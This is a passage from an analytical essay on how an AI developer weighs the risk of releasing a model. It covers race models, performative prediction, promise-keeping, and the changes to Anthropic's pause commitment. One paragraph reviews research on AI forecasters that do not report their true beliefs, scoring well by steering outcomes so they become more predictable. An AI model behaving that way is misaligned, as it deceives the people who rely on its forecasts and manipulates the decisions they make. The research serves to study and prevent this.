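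If teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If teams also know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, so it could expect a payoff of at most 0.2. It can expect the same payoff by letting the leader win, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. At any higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by competing, so the leader stops at 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

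The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous in every row when teams know more. With private information, where teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, even a strong leader cuts safety if one rival is close behind. But full information can be safer than private information when enmity and *μ* are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when *μ* is high and information is private, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

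This result is awkward for developers that publish detailed tests of their models, because rivals can use the tests to see how far ahead or behind they are. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, and Armstrong and colleagues expect greater trust to reduce enmity and therefore risk.

### Rivals that are behind, and releases that come too early

In that model, a narrow lead is dangerous when everyone knows about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary GovAI draft about competition between states, finds that the danger depends on the rival. In the draft's model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy, and a state that deploys can choose a more powerful version or a safer one.

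In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky version of a technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a hostile state that is only slightly behind may gamble on a risky version because it sees no other way to win, and the danger then falls if it catches up. Making the technology safer can raise the total risk, because states respond by deploying more powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. Greater hostility never lowers the risk.

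Qi studies when companies release their models. Waiting gives a company time to improve its model, but the first to release takes more than half the market. Suppose quality reaches 63% of its maximum after one year and keeps improving more slowly, profits lose 10% of their value for each year of delay, and the first company to release gets 60% of the market. By Qi's formulas, a company without competitors would release after about 2.4 years, at 91% of maximum quality. With one competitor, the first release would come after about 0.7 years, at 51%.

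Qi assumes that better models do less harm. That is reasonable for mistakes such as bad medical advice. But better models may do more harm when the risk is help with biological weapons, because extra months of development can make a model more useful to an attacker.

All three models help assessors see which facts matter, but none can supply B's 0.8 or 0.2. Nobody has measured enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, or found the value of *μ* for AI development. All three also rely on the assumption that competitors calculate their best choices correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* has a single winner, whereas real companies release many models and several can cause harm. Its teams are also alike until chance gives them their capabilities. If one of five teams drops out at *μ* = 2 and full enmity, with nobody knowing any team's capability, the risk falls from 60% to 50%, but the model cannot show what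 happens if that team was more careful than the rest.

### The case for staying in front

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because, without that careful team, less careful companies would set the pace of development. In the example with A and B, this means A's decision affects both whether B releases its model and how dangerous that model is.

Suppose B will release with probability 0.8 whatever A does. If A releases, the two models carry the same risks as before, and the total is still 2.6%. If A holds back, B's model carries a 4% risk instead of 2%, and the total is 0.8 × 4%, or 3.2%. A's release now lowers the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. The two options would be equally risky if B's model carried a 3.25% risk when A holds back.

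The earlier formula for the effect of A's release becomes *a* + *p*₁*b*₁ − *p*₀*b*₀, where *b*₁ is the risk of B's model if A releases and *b*₀ is its risk if A holds back. A negative result favours release. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even risk depends heavily on how likely B is to release without A:

| Probability that B releases if A holds back | Risk of B's model in A's absence at which the options break even |
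|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 3.25% |
| 1.0 | 2.6% |

With the original 0.2, the total risk if A held back would be only 0.8%, even if B's risk doubled to 4%, against 2.6% if A released. With 0.8, the case for release still fails if A has underestimated the danger of its own model and the true figure is above 1.6%. It also fails if A's release raises the risk of B's model from 2% to more than 2.75%, perhaps because B copies A's abilities but not its safeguards.

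The doubling from 2% to 4% needs an explanation. A's customers might move to B and use a less protected model, or B might lose access to safety methods that A would have published. But A can withhold one model and still do safety research, as Anthropic did with its internal Model 2 in August 2026. An assessor who assumes that withholding a model ends all of A's safety work is comparing release with leaving the industry. B might also become more careful without pressure from A, in which case the 4% would be too high even if A left the industry.

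### Is it a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to compare AI development to a race. They are writing about the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies too. A race has a finish line, and they see none in AI, where each advance gives only a temporary lead. Users switch easily between models, so the leader cannot count on keeping its customers. Knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. They accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, paid access to models and staff who change jobs.

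The strongest reply is that AI systems might soon improve their own successors, and a small lead would then grow into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson answer that such improvement would probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity, so competitors would soon catch up. If they are wrong, a short lead could matter a great deal.

They also warn that belief in a race can create one. If each country invests more because it fears the other, each will see the other's extra spending as proof that its fear was justified. A developer that takes its rivals' speed as given may likewise mistake a reaction to its own work for an independent threat.

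However, the calculation about A and B doesn't require a lasting lead. If B's model would be more dangerous without A for even one year, the calculation should include that year. The sceptics' point about leaking knowledge matters more here, because it suggests that A's restraint would also slow B down.

### What could be measured

People often use the distance between companies or countries to judge whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that depend on the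 United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips.

Suppose American progress stopped when Chinese developers were seven months behind. If they kept their present speed, they would catch up in seven months. If half of that speed came from a steady supply of new American models, they would need 14 months. It could take somewhere in between, because they could keep learning from the American models that already existed. So if distillation explains most of China's progress, there is less reason to expect China to overtake the United States during a pause.

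Unplanned delays could help measure such effects. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 for its own reasons, not because of a slump that affected every developer. Analysts could compare its rivals' release plans from before the pause with what those rivals did afterwards. A single case would prove little, especially as the Hugging Face breach may have made the rivals more cautious too, but several delays with different causes would be informative.

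Analysts could estimate how much distillation helps a rival by tracking its progress after a developer blocks the accounts it was using. According to Anthropic, MiniMax's campaign targeted coding and the use of software tools. If MiniMax's later models improved more slowly at those skills than at others after Anthropic cut off access, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much the access had helped. Analysts would also need to know what other models MiniMax was using, since it might switch to another American one.

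Parts of the risk from B's model are easier to study. Outside testers can run the same tests on both companies' models, and records from a temporary shutdown of A's service could show where its users go. But these methods all measure short interruptions or small changes. A week's shutdown would not show whether A's staff, investors and customers would all move to B if A stopped for good.

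## Making forecasts that change what they forecast

When developer A's forecasters estimate how likely developer B is to release its model, A's leaders read the estimate before deciding whether to release their own. Their decision then affects B, so the forecast has helped to cause the outcome it predicted and may come true for that reason alone. Sociologists and economists studied this problem long before large AI models existed, and computer scientists have worked out much of the mathematics since 2020.

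### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, and they rush to withdraw their savings. Within two days the bank has failed, and whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also gives the example of two countries that think war is inevitable, arm against each other and end up fighting.

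Merton also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction false. For example, if a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to it and fill it up.

Outcomes alone cannot show that a prophecy was self-fulfilling, because they match what it predicted. Merton found a better test in American trade unions, which often excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of these workers little choice but to work for employers facing strikes. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had started to admit Black workers. The evidence came from unions that had changed their behaviour. Similarly, once A has released its model, it cannot learn from B's behaviour whether B would otherwise have held back.

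### When a public forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. A forecaster who adjusted for the reaction would face a new reaction to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed that a public forecast can sometimes take the reaction into account and still be correct.

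Their argument uses a function *R* that gives the outcome for every possible forecast. If forecasters announce *q*, the outcome is *R*(*q*). A forecast is self-confirming if

*q* = *R*(*q*).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and *R* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, at least one fixed point exists. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), explains why with a drawing. Forecasts run along the bottom of a square and outcomes run up the side, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of *R* starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. Since the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

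The theorem guarantees that this forecast exists, but not that forecasters can reach it by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected a philosopher who had read it as a claim about trial and error. If *R*(*q*) = 1 − *q*, for example, a forecast of 0.5 is correct. But a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.2 and a forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.8, so forecasters who start at either number and keep correcting themselves alternate between the two for ever.

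To find the right forecast directly, forecasters need to know *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief produces a different *R*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

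Thresholds can also break the continuity that the theorem needs. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the published chance of B's release is above 50%. The actual chance is 20% if the regulator steps in and 80% if it doesn't. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low, and every higher forecast is too high. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing their forecast at random. Here they could announce 50% about half the time and 51% otherwise. Their forecasts would average about 50%, and B would release about half the time, but each announcement would be off by about 30 percentage points. The forecasts pass Perdomo's tests only because those tests treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Such forecasts would be no use to A, which has to act on one announcement.

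### An accurate forecast that supports a worse decision

B releases with probability 0.8 if A releases and 0.2 if A holds back, as before. Suppose A's leaders are also more willing to release the more likely B is to do so, because restraint seems pointless if B will release anyway. To keep the arithmetic simple, let A's probability of releasing equal *q*, its forecast of the probability that B releases. B's probability of releasing is then 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

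The self-confirming forecast solves *q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives 0.5. If the forecasters first announced 0.8, B would release with probability 0.68. If they then announced 0.68, the probability would fall to 0.61, and repeating this would give 0.56 and then 0.54, approaching 0.5.

Forecasters who announce a 0.5 probability that B will release will have an excellent record, because B releases half the time. The expected total risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2%, or 1.5%. If A committed to holding back, B's probability would fall to 0.2 and the total risk to 0.4%. A forecast of 0.2 would then be as accurate as 0.5 was before, so accuracy gives A no reason to prefer the safer situation.

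Like any single forecast, the accurate one also makes the release appear to add one percentage point of risk when it actually adds 2.2. If A's leaders think the benefits of release justify at most 1.5 points of extra risk, they will release when they should have held back, and B will still behave as forecast.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve this. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which have no effect on events. If A's leaders act on a confidential forecast, it is not private in this sense, because B reacts to A's actions even without seeing the forecast.

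### Two forecasts that can both last

A's willingness to release may rise unevenly with the forecast. Leaders might dismiss a small chance that B releases, treat a large one as a certainty, and be undecided only in between. In this version of the example, A always holds back if the forecast is 0.4 or lower, always releases if it is 0.6 or higher, and becomes steadily more likely to release between those values. As the forecast rises, B's probability of releasing follows a rough S-shape, staying at 0.2 at first, then climbing steeply and levelling off at 0.8.

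This curve crosses the diagonal three times, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so all three forecasts would come true. But the middle one is fragile, because small errors grow when forecasters correct themselves:

| First forecast | B's probability after the first forecast | B's probability after forecasters adopt that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

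That leaves two self-confirming forecasts that can last. At 0.2 the total risk is 0.4%, and at 0.8 it is 2.6%. Two teams of forecasters whose first guesses differ by only ten points could end up with one at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and both would seem to have been proved right. Merton's bank similarly survives or fails according to what its depositors expect.

Whether there are two such forecasts depends on how people react to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid roads they expect to be busy are hermits. In his model, expectations are self-fulfilling when nearly everyone is a tracker. B is a tracker in the example above. A rival that saw A's restraint as an opportunity would be a hermit. Its probability of releasing would fall as the forecast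 rose, and a falling curve can cross the diagonal only once.

### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In one example, a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to people the model rates as risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

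In their notation, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(*θ*), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters *θ*. This definition is causal, like the conditional forecasts that A needs.

A loss function ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on a case *Z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

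PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*).

"Risk" here means expected loss, not the chance of a catastrophe. Changing the model's parameters affects this loss in two ways, because it alters both the model's predictions and the cases it has to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". A video service can learn what viewers like, or it can use its recommendations to steer them towards videos that are easier to predict.

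An optimal predictor has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A stable predictor has the lowest loss of any available model on the data that it produces itself, so comparing it with other models on those data gives no reason to change it. Stability is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-confirming forecast. A company can check stability with the data it already has, but checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable predictors to echo chambers.

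Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50% gives a 60% chance of heads, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because heads then comes up 62.5% of the time. But the forecast with the smallest expected squared error (the squared gap between the forecast and a result counted as 0 or 1) is 66.7%, even though heads then comes up only 63.3% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin less random, which reduces the expected error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds to it.

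The loss can measure something other than accuracy, such as the harm from a catastrophe. In the first version of the A and B example, the forecast that led to the least harm would be 0, because A would then hold back. But that forecast would be false, since B would still release with probability 0.2. A would do better to ask for honest forecasts and choose the safer action itself.

### When retraining settles down

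Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data that the last one produced, put it into use, collect new data and start again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable predictor if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. The strong convexity *γ* describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The more sharply it curves, the less the best parameters move when the data shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges to that predictor if this number is below 1.

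If the loss is half the squared error, *β* and *γ* both equal 1 in the A and B example. B's probability is 0.2 + 0.6*q*, so *ε* is 0.6 and each correction removes 40% of the remaining error, as in the sequence 0.8, 0.68, 0.61. On the steep part of the S-shaped curve, *ε* is 3, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of the three conditions is missing. They simulated a lender whose applicants could change details such as how many credit lines they had to get a better rating. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant of retraining that limits how far the model moves each round. The forecasters who went back and forth between 0.8 and 0.2 would have reached 0.5 in one step if they had moved only halfway.

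Retraining can also converge to a bad predictor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal predictors are close together when predictions have little influence, but they can be far apart when predictions have more. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the predictor with the highest performative risk whenever *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*.

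The first A and B example falls in that range. Its self-confirming forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. If the forecast is 0, A holds back and B releases with probability 0.2, so the expected squared error is 0.2. If the forecast is 1, A releases and B follows with probability 0.8, which also gives an expected squared error of 0.2. Forecasters who cared only about their score would therefore announce 0 or 1, even though B's decision is uncertain in both cases. They would have no reason to prefer 0 to 1, although 0 leads to a total risk of 0.4% and 1 leads to 2.6%.

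### Several forecasters at once

B probably forecasts A's behaviour too. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to several predictors that shape the same data, and distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a stable equilibrium, each predictor's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing its model, even after counting the effect of that change on the data. Narang and colleagues consider Nash equilibria more informative but harder to find.

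This resembles the choice between ignoring one's own influence and accounting for it. But even in a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other players' models as given. If B is one of the players, A can't use either kind of equilibrium to predict how B would change its plans in response.

Several predictors can also be less stable than one. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) shows that the predictors' models can shift from settling down to behaving chaotically. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general condition for stability. They build a matrix of how strongly each predictor's model can shift every other predictor's best reply, then calculate its spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance can grow per round in the long run. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium.

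Suppose two companies, A and B, affect only each other. A change by A shifts B's best reply by half as much, and a change by B shifts A's best reply by 1.5 times as much. A disturbance that travels from A to B and back returns at 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of its original size, so it dies out. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.75, about 0.87. If B reacted by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the disturbance would return at 120% and the guarantee would no longer hold. An older test, which adds up the strength of all the links regardless of who affects whom, would not certify even the first case. Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which losses keep growing for a long time, whatever method the players use, if each has only local information.

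Other recent results do not need this condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers players that use "no-regret" methods, which do about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice would have done. If every player uses one, a random draw from the whole history of their joint choices is approximately stable. This result could suit navigation apps, which recommend routes all day and can vary them with little harm. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

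### What carries over to AI developers

Applying this theory to A and B is an analogy. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, Simon about elections, and Perdomo and colleagues about matters such as lending, traffic and policing. None of them modelled AI developers forecasting one another's releases. Arbel and Tokson apply the older idea of a self-fulfilling belief to AI, warning that belief in a race can create one, but they do not use the mathematics.

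The same basic logic applies whenever A acts on its forecast and B reacts to A. An accurate forecast can then support a worse decision, and a steep enough response can make several different forecasts self-confirming.

The results on retraining carry over much less well, because they rely on repetition. A bank can observe thousands of loans under one model before it trains the next. A would need almost 100 comparable decisions to estimate a probability near one half to within ten percentage points, but a developer makes only a few major releases a year. Even if A could measure B's probability exactly each time, a forecast that started at 0.8 would need five rounds of correction to come within three percentage points of 0.5.

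A cannot repeat the same decision under the same conditions either. Perdomo and colleagues assume that *D*(*θ*) stays fixed, so that a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is used. But after A releases a model, B may have copied its methods, hired new staff or raised more money. B would then respond differently even to an identical release.

Nobody knows the response curve, and there is little evidence on how rivals react. The self-confirming forecast also depends on how much weight A's leaders give to the forecast. If they gave it only half the weight, and were otherwise set on releasing, A's probability of releasing would be 0.5 + 0.5*q*. The self-confirming forecast would then rise from 0.5 to 0.71, even though B would react to A as before.

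Acting on forecasts also limits what A can learn. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A developer that watched only its closest rival could similarly misjudge the rest of the industry. A makes too few decisions, and can learn too little from each, to count on experience to correct its forecasting errors.

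### Comparing the remedies

**Forecasts for each decision.** A can ask for two conditional forecasts, 0.8 if it releases and 0.2 if it holds back. These forecasts don't depend on how likely A is to release, so the forecasters no longer need to guess how A will respond to them.

The weakness is that A will only test one of the two answers. It could test both by sometimes deciding at random, but no responsible company would do that with a model that might cause a catastrophe. The answers can also change if they become public, or if B cares about A's reasons. B might react differently to a delay caused by a frightening test result than to one caused by a shortage of chips.

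Forecasters could give a range, saying that B's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This is honest, and A's decision cannot make it false, but it leaves out that A's decision largely determines where in the range B's probability falls. Using the full range for both options, A would calculate a total risk of 1.4% to 2.6% if it releases and 0.4% to 1.6% if it holds back. These results overlap, so holding back might appear riskier.

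Ranges are more useful when each is tied to a particular decision. If A releases and B's probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, the total risk is 2.4% to 2.8%. If A holds back and B's probability is between 0.1 and 0.4, the total risk is 0.2% to 0.8%. A then knows that holding back is safer, despite considerable uncertainty about B.

An outside panel has no stake in A's release, which removes one source of bias. But the panel still has influence if A's leaders act on its forecast. If A also pays the panel for accuracy, the panel has a motive to steer those leaders toward an outcome it can predict accurately.

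AI safety researchers have studied this problem with an AI system, rather than a company, as the forecaster. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* deals with scoring methods that normally reward honest probabilities. A system that can influence events can also score well by making the outcome more predictable, so it may not report what it believes. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines a change to the training that stops rewarding the system for its effect on the world. With this change, the system tends towards self-confirming forecasts. In the A and B example, it would no longer have an incentive to announce 0 or 1, but it would settle on 0.5, which still supports the worse decision.

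Asking the panel for separate forecasts for each decision helps, but the panel still has some motive to influence A's choice. If B would release with probability 0.9 after A releases and 0.4 after A holds back, B's choice is easier to predict when A releases. A panel that wanted a good score could exaggerate the danger of holding back to get A to release, and nobody would then check the exaggerated figure. A flat fee would remove that motive, but also the reward for taking care.

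A forecast has no influence if A seals it until after the decision. It can't help with that decision, but it can show how well the forecasters understand B, which is useful to know before A relies on them for the next one. For the decision itself, A's best option is to ask outsiders for a range for each possible choice. The low figure for holding back still assumes that B believes A will keep holding back.

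## Predicting or deciding one's own later conduct

A's assessors also need a view of what their own company will do next month and next year. Suppose they write, "We would not pause anyway." If they treat this as a fact, they have no safer option to compare with continuing. But the company's leaders can still decide whether to pause.

### Predicting an act while choosing it

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in a 1977 paper on decision models that people cannot assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. Isaac Levi, also a philosopher, argued the same in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

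Spohn's argument starts from decision theorists' common practice of measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. If someone offers A's chief executive a bet that A will pause, she can win it by pausing. She will accept if the prize is worth more to her than what she would lose by pausing, so her answer shows what she wants rather than how likely she thinks a pause is.

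Levi argued that people who are deliberating cannot take it for granted that they will choose well, because they can only choose between actions they regard as possible. Suppose the chief executive is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that pausing is irrational. She must then be certain that she won't pause, so she no longer regards pausing as possible and has nothing left to choose between.

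The decision theorist James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002, and Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends the opposite of Levi's slogan. One reply is that the bet shows only that betting measures belief badly when the bettor controls the result. Another is that people have plenty of evidence about themselves. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's order, and it would be odd if she could no longer do so once she started deciding what to order.

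In practice, much of the argument holds despite the replies. Even if the chief executive can estimate how likely she is to go ahead, a high estimate is not a reason to do so.

In a company, one person often predicts what another will decide. Neither Levi nor Spohn rules out an analyst putting a 90% chance on the chief executive refusing to pause, because the analyst is forecasting someone else's act. But the two people who approve Anthropic's risk reports, including its chief executive, also decide what the company does about them. If they sign a report that assumes there will be no pause, they turn the analyst's forecast into a decision.

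### Professor Procrastinate

Next year's decisions are different because A's present leaders may not be able to settle them now. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) imagine a Professor Procrastinate who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less qualified will write the review.

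Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should decline. They are actualists, who judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own habits stand in the way. They object that actualism lets people escape duties by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter answer that he also ought to accept and write, so he is still at fault. The objection to possibilism is that it recommends a step that will foreseeably lead to the worst result.

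A could face the same choice. Suppose it is deciding this year whether to train a larger model, and next year it will decide whether to wait for adequate safeguards before releasing it. The risk is 1% if A doesn't train the model, 0.5% if it trains and waits (because it can use the model to strengthen defences), and 3% if it trains and releases early. If *w* is the probability that A would wait, the risk from training, in per cent, is

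0.5*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2.5*w*.

Training is the safer choice only if *w* is above 0.8. A possibilist would recommend training whatever the value of *w*, as long as A can wait.

A risk assessment should use the actualist calculation, since the public bears the risk of what A does, not of what it could have done. But A can sometimes change *w*. In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore suggests a middle position, on which a course of action counts as an option if the person can secure it by what she intends now. On this view, "train and wait" is an option if A can guarantee this year that it will wait, for example by giving an outside body a veto, but not if A can only hope to be patient.

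The forecast will be out of date next year, when A's leaders choose whether to wait. They cannot excuse an early release by saying that somebody predicted it.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can abandon its own best plan even if it has steady goals and none of Professor Procrastinate's weakness. In their example, it would be best for nobody to build on a flood plain, so the government says it will not pay for flood protection there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, and people build because they foresee this.

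In a simplified version of their model, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are what people do in the first and second periods, *π* is the government's policy in the second, and *S* measures how good the overall result is. People anticipate the policy, so *x*₁ depends on *π*, and *x*₂ depends on both *x*₁ and *π*. A government planning in advance chooses *π* so that

∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*) + (∂*x*₁/∂*π*)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

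The last term is the effect the policy has by changing what people do beforehand. By the second period, *x*₁ is in the past, so the government drops that term and, unless the term was zero, chooses a different policy. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose A promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind. If B believes the promise, it improves its own safeguards, which lowers the total risk by 1 percentage point. An actual pause would raise the risk by 0.3 points, because less careful companies would lead development. Making and keeping the promise therefore lowers the risk by 0.7 points. But when the time comes to pause, B has already made its improvements, so the only remaining effect of keeping the promise is to raise the risk by 0.3 points. Leaders who cared only about safety would want to break it. If B foresees this, it won't improve its safeguards, and A's promise achieves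 nothing.

Companies are more exposed to this problem than individuals. The leaders who made a promise may have left by the time it falls due, and their successors may see it as someone else's. New investors may have bought shares expecting rapid growth. Employees who joined because of the promise have little power to enforce it. But a company can bind itself in ways a person usually can't, through its charter, its contracts and the people it appoints to its board.

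### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It expected its most immediate commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The board had to approve any changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

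Anthropic had already excluded other companies' language models from its baseline in a footnote, which stated that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make one from its own models acceptable. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part.

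In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader escape clause, again in a footnote. It might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Anthropic dropped the promise about finances from the new version but kept its plans for pausing procedures and exercises. In May 2025, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

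Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the general promise to pause. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" alone. It retained some narrower promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4, now in force, has an appendix on such commitments.

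### Anthropic's case for the change

The main argument was that a careful company that paused alone would let others set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness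 and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He denies that voluntary pauses were ever a core aim of such policies. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than they otherwise would have been. That target was ambitious but achievable. He saw no way to meet the higher targets in time without a pause that might last years, which he thought would be a mistake.

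Karnofsky also expects that no leading company would pause significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in admitting it. OpenAI's partial training pause in August 2026 weakens that prediction somewhat, although the Hugging Face breach also contributed to the pause. Karnofsky considered keeping the promise until Anthropic needed the escape clause, but thought this would send a worse signal. He thought other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and few people would be alarmed because the evidence would still be ambiguous.

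### How others judged it

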